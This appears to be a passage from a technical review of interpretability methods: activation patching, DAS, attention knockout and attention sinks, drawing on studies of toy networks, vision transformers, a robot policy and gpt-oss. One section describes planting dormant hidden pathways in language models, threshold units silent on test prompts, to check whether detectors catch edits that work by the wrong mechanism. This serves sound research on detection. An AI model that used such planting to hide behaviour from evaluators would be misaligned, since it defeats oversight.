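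$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. If an edit changes layer 12 but the change cancels out before the last layer, the change is harmless for a claim about the model's answer but not for a claim about layer 12.

Pernicious divergence takes two forms. It can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behavior after the edit. It can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tested but alters behavior in others.

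The example that Grant and colleagues give for hidden pathways is a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B state.

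| State | $h$ | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce class A, but the first does so only through the third unit, which no natural state activates. A researcher who looked only at the predicted class would count both edits as confirmation.

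Grant and colleagues point out that the prediction no longer flips if the researcher moves the edited state to the nearest point between the natural A states. This test is imperfect because a network may not process an average of natural states as it processes the states themselves. Here, both edited states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which the network scores as 0. The correction therefore also undoes the second edit, in which an ordinary unit caused the flip.

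Extending the network with a third class, C, and an extra signal from the context illustrates dormant changes. The first edited state gives A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above, whereas no natural state gives C for a signal below 1. An experiment that used only signals below 0.75 would miss the switch to C.

They also prove that patching can create unnatural combinations of natural parts. If the natural states fill a disk of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from one state with the other coordinate from another can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disk. With enough samples, patching produces points outside the set of natural states unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinates. Patching one head from another prompt carries the same risk.

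Grant and colleagues found that edited vectors diverged from natural ones in all three methods they examined. One was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in a model's internal space so that swapping it between two inputs changes the answer as predicted. They measured the divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the edited vectors would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. In every case, it was larger than the distance between two natural samples. They note that this doesn't by itself make the methods' conclusions wrong.

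In a simulated task, training DAS to keep edited vectors close to natural ones with the intended properties lowered the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of the edits still gave the intended answer. The resulting directions also worked better on new classes. This training reduces the risk of opening a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it, because even a small divergence can open one.

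### Right answers through planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, or "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king. Each planted unit computes

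$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in D}\, u \cdot \tilde{x} + \delta$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to an MLP at the last position, $u$ is a fixed direction, $D$ is the set of test prompts, and $\delta$ is a small margin. The threshold $b$ is higher than any test prompt can reach, so the unit stays silent and the model behaves as before until an intervention pushes it past the threshold.

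Some pathways were new units, and others drove existing neurons beyond their normal range. In the hardest version, called in-range, the pathway acted on 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, including patching and DAS. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer but stopped doing so when they switched off the planted pathways.

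Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) detects hidden pathways without requiring their locations in advance. It reruns the edited model while keeping the activation of every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. The score is the resulting drop in the logit difference between the two answers, divided by the typical difference in natural runs. A high score means the decision depended on MLP activations outside the natural range.

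The table compares detectors by the probability that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers both tasks and all four models.

| Score | Pathways visible in single neurons | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural states, where the edit was made | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, after moving activity toward nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

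Distance from natural states was often a worse guide than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often required a larger change. A third distance measure did better in some models and worse in others.

HPC's high scores in the first column are partly a result of the test's design, because the natural range of a new, silent unit is zero and holding it there is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. The in-range pathways are the real test, and no version of HPC handled them reliably.

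Training an intervention to succeed made the problem worse. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers lowered this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious direction. On verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes depended heavily on such neurons. These figures are weak evidence about pathways that stay within the normal range, because the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of that kind. Tests on planted pathways show what a detector can find, but do not show how often such pathways exist in ordinary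 models.

### From internal vectors to attention weights

Neither study edited attention weights directly, but the theory still applies because an attention edit affects the rest of the model only through what the head adds to the residual stream. A new row of weights has no effect on the rest of the model if the weighted sum of value vectors stays the same, but a changed sum can open a hidden pathway, as any other change to the stream can.

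The percentages don't carry over to attention knockout, because Liu and Chen changed one vector at one position, while a typical knockout removes hundreds of edges across several layers. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss an attention edit whose effects pass through later heads. The distance results suggest that an edit shouldn't be judged by how strange its attention pattern looks, although neither study tested this. The DAS results suggest caution about steering methods that choose heads by their effect on the output, since they could also favor routes the model doesn't normally use.

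### Empty and full sinks

Researchers often remove attention sinks by accident, which makes sinks a useful test case. Su and colleagues report that sinks tend to be separator tokens in BERT, early tokens and punctuation in language models, and background patches in vision transformers. A control that blocks "irrelevant" tokens may therefore block a sink.

The two kinds of sink that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers should respond differently to edits. One kind lets a head do nothing. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value must satisfy

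$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 99% of the attention on the sink, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V = 8$, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.13.

Fesser and colleagues first tested this in a one-layer transformer that had to leave some tokens unchanged and set others to zero. Tokens that needed no change put 99.3% of their attention on a sink whose value vector was about 1/125 the length of ordinary ones.

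| Edit to the sink | Error on the task | Change in tokens that use the sink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Remove attention to it and renormalize | 0.144 | 0.500 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.979 |

Pretrained vision transformers showed the same pattern. For sinks with near-zero values, zeroing the value hardly changed the final image representations, but removing attention to the sink changed them much more. The damage therefore came from attention shifting to other tokens, not from losing the sink's content.

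For sinks that send a shared vector, both zeroing the value and removing attention changed the result substantially. Replacing the value with the sink value from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. The model apparently depended on the shared vector, even though the vector held little information about the particular image. A large drop after a knockout therefore doesn't show that the blocked edges carry information about the input.

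### Four kinds of edit in a robot policy

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these edits in π0.5, the robot model from the earlier knockout experiments. The model plans 50 actions at a time by refining random noise in ten steps. Each action is a token that can attend to the other actions and to a prefix of a start token, the camera images and the instruction.

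The start token seemed to be an attention sink that carried little information. In the second layer, it received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with 12.50 for a typical image token. Zheng and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the output of the attention layers and, separately, the final actions.

| Edit to the start token | Average change in attention output | Median change in final actions |
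|---|---|---|
| Block attention to it and renormalize | 5.67 | 0.036 |
| Set its value to zero | 2.96 | 0.238 |
| Use its value from another observation | not measured | 0.003 |

Blocking disturbed the layer almost twice as much as zeroing, but changed the final actions far less. The layer averages exclude queries that put nearly all their attention on the start token, including about half the queries in the second layer, so they may not reflect the most extreme cases. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but later layers may be largely unaffected by the extra content that blocking brings in while depending on the fixed vector that zeroing removes.

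The replacement result supports the second half of this explanation. The start token's value was almost interchangeable between observations, but setting it to zero mattered. The token therefore behaved more like a sink that sends a shared vector. A short value can still contribute a lot if it gets enough attention. In the second layer, the product of the start token's attention weight and value length was 0.78 × 0.73, or about 0.57. The corresponding figure for all the image tokens together was roughly 0.15, and they received only 1.2% of the attention.

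They also ran the robot in simulation. The results below come from three separate runs, each with its own baseline. Two runs of the same unedited policy gave different outcomes in 7–11% of episodes, so only comparisons within a run are meaningful.

| Edit | Successes without the edit | Successes with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token: block attention | 107 of 250 | 116 | +3.6 |
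| Start token: zero value | 107 of 250 | 140 | +13.2 |
| Start token: value from another task | 107 of 250 | 107 | 0.0 |
| First and last actions: block attention | 113 of 250 | 121 | +3.2 |
| First and last actions: zero values | 113 of 250 | 120 | +2.8 |
| First and last actions: replace values, three donors | 113 of 250 | 104, 95, 105 | −3.6, −7.2, −3.2 |
| Third and fourth actions: replace values | 113 of 250 | 42 | −28.4 |
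| Third and fifth actions: replace values | 113 of 250 | 50 | −25.2 |
| Attention among actions: shared profile | 58 of 150 | 64 | +4.0 |
| Attention among actions: shuffled profile | 58 of 150 | 5 | −35.3 |
| Attention among actions: same weights on different actions | 58 of 150 | 6 | −34.7 |
| Attention among actions: uniform | 58 of 150 | 6 | −34.7 |

Setting the start token's value to zero made the robot more successful, and a second run also showed a gain, though a smaller one of 6.0 points. The edit also made the 50 actions differ more from one another, so it may have created a new state that happens to help in these tasks, rather than removed some harm the token does in the normal model. Zheng and colleagues observed the gain in only one version of the model and leave its cause open.

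Previous work had called the first and last action tokens sinks because they attract extra attention. But they received only 5.4% of the attention on actions, compared with 4.0% under uniform attention, and their value vectors had normal lengths. The researchers then replaced the value vectors of some action tokens with ones from another observation of the same task, rescaled to the length of the originals. Replacing those of the third to fifth actions did far more harm than replacing those at the ends, although two of the three replacements at the ends changed the executed actions more.

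That contrast doesn't show that the third to fifth actions carry more necessary information. Replacing a value can mislead the model as well as remove information, and the researchers didn't try blocking those tokens or zeroing their values. The robot executes only the first five actions before planning again, so it never used the last action. The comparison also didn't match the amount of attention each pair received.

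The last four rows of the table test routing by changing how each query distributes its attention among the actions while keeping its total attention to them fixed. The shared profile, averaged from normal runs on other tasks, makes attention depend only on the distance between two actions. It preserved success, but shuffling it nearly eliminated success. The shuffled attention rows were about as sharp as the originals, so the arrangement of the weights mattered more than their concentration. On two further tasks, however, the shared profile lowered successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21 out of 50, so averages from normal runs can still be wrong for a new task.

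### Models with a built-in sink

The extra logit that OpenAI's gpt-oss models add to each softmax lets a head do nothing without using a token as a sink, because it has no value vector. Each head learns its own sink logit $\beta$. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes the attention weights as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(\beta) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Let $p$ be the share that goes to the sink logit, $m$ the total weight on the blocked tokens, and $a$ and $b$ the average values of the blocked and remaining tokens. A knockout then changes the head's output by

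$$\Delta = m\left(\frac{1-m-p}{1-m}\,b - a\right)$$

When $p = 0$, this is the ordinary knockout formula. As $p$ approaches $1-m$, the change approaches $-ma$, the same as value zeroing. For example, if the sink logit holds 0.48 of the attention and the researcher blocks tokens that hold 0.20 in total, 40% of the freed weight goes to the remaining tokens and the rest goes to the sink logit, where it adds nothing to the output.

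This outlet isn't a token, so blocking the start of the prompt doesn't remove it. Even blocking every token is well defined, because the head then outputs zero. Knockout should therefore create fewer unusual outputs in these models, although Wang didn't test this.

Wang measured where attention goes in gpt-oss-20b, using eight passages of 1,024 tokens. In the 12 layers that attend only to nearby text, the sink logit received 48% of the attention and the first token only 0.3%. In the 12 layers that can attend to the whole text, the sink logit received 34%. But in six of those layers the first token still received 9–17%, and its value vector was at least as long as a typical one, so blocking the first token there could remove real content.

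Giving attention heads a built-in way to switch off their output also may not eliminate sinks that send a shared vector. When Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with gates for this purpose, the number of empty sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0.00, but the number of sinks with sizable values rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

### Reducing the risk

The easiest precaution is to run both knockout and value zeroing. The head's outputs then differ by exactly $mb$, the extra content that renormalization draws from the remaining tokens. If only knockout does damage, that extra content is a likely cause. If only zeroing does damage, the head may need a component that all the values share, which renormalization restores. If both do similar damage, neither side effect is likely to be the whole explanation, though later layers could still be responding unnaturally to the missing content.

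Applying an edit gradually can reveal effects that appear only under extreme conditions. If only a fraction $t$ of the shift is added in the network with three hidden units, the score for the second B state is $0.25t$, so it rises immediately, while the score for the first stays at zero until $t$ reaches two-thirds and the hidden unit activates. A late jump is therefore suspicious, although models can also cross thresholds in normal use. In the robot, halving the start token's value raised success by 5.6 points, compared with 6.0 for zeroing it in the same run, so the gain didn't require removing the value completely.

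The random-head comparisons described earlier don't ensure that the control edit moves as much attention as the edit being tested. Researchers need control edits in the same heads with a similar total weight to rule out the possibility that losing any comparable amount of attention would have had the same effect. Edits of equal weight can still change a head's output by very different amounts if one token is an empty sink, so the control should match the size of that change as well. A dominant sink may have no suitable match because no other token receives nearly as much attention. Researchers can then leave the sink's weight alone and redistribute attention only among the other tokens, much as Zheng and colleagues kept the total attention to actions fixed.

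One objection to editing attention weights is that no query or key produced the edited weights. Taking the replacement pattern from a natural run on a single input partly answers this, because the head can produce that pattern. But the weights now apply to different values, so the head's output and its combination with the outputs of other heads may still be new. An average pattern answers the objection less well, since the head may never produce the average itself. A shuffled version of the natural pattern is a useful control because it shows whether the arrangement of the weights matters or only the set of weights.

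Researchers can also compare the length of the edited head's output with its range on ordinary inputs. This catches an output that is suddenly several times longer than usual, as when a knockout removes the head's sink, but misses one of normal length that points in the wrong direction. Wang added disturbances to the shorter half of the value vectors in a 124-million-parameter model. Disturbances taken from real values in other texts raised the loss by 0.48, while random ones of the same length raised it by only 0.032. Rescaling a replacement value to the original length therefore doesn't make the edit neutral.

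Grant and colleagues recommend checking which later units become active and repeating the edit in different contexts. These checks can reveal hidden pathways and dormant changes that can't be seen at the edited head. Checking units one at a time would still miss an unusual combination of normal activations. Where the research question allows it, resampling the text avoids this problem because the model computes all of its own attention. Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to validate their knockouts.
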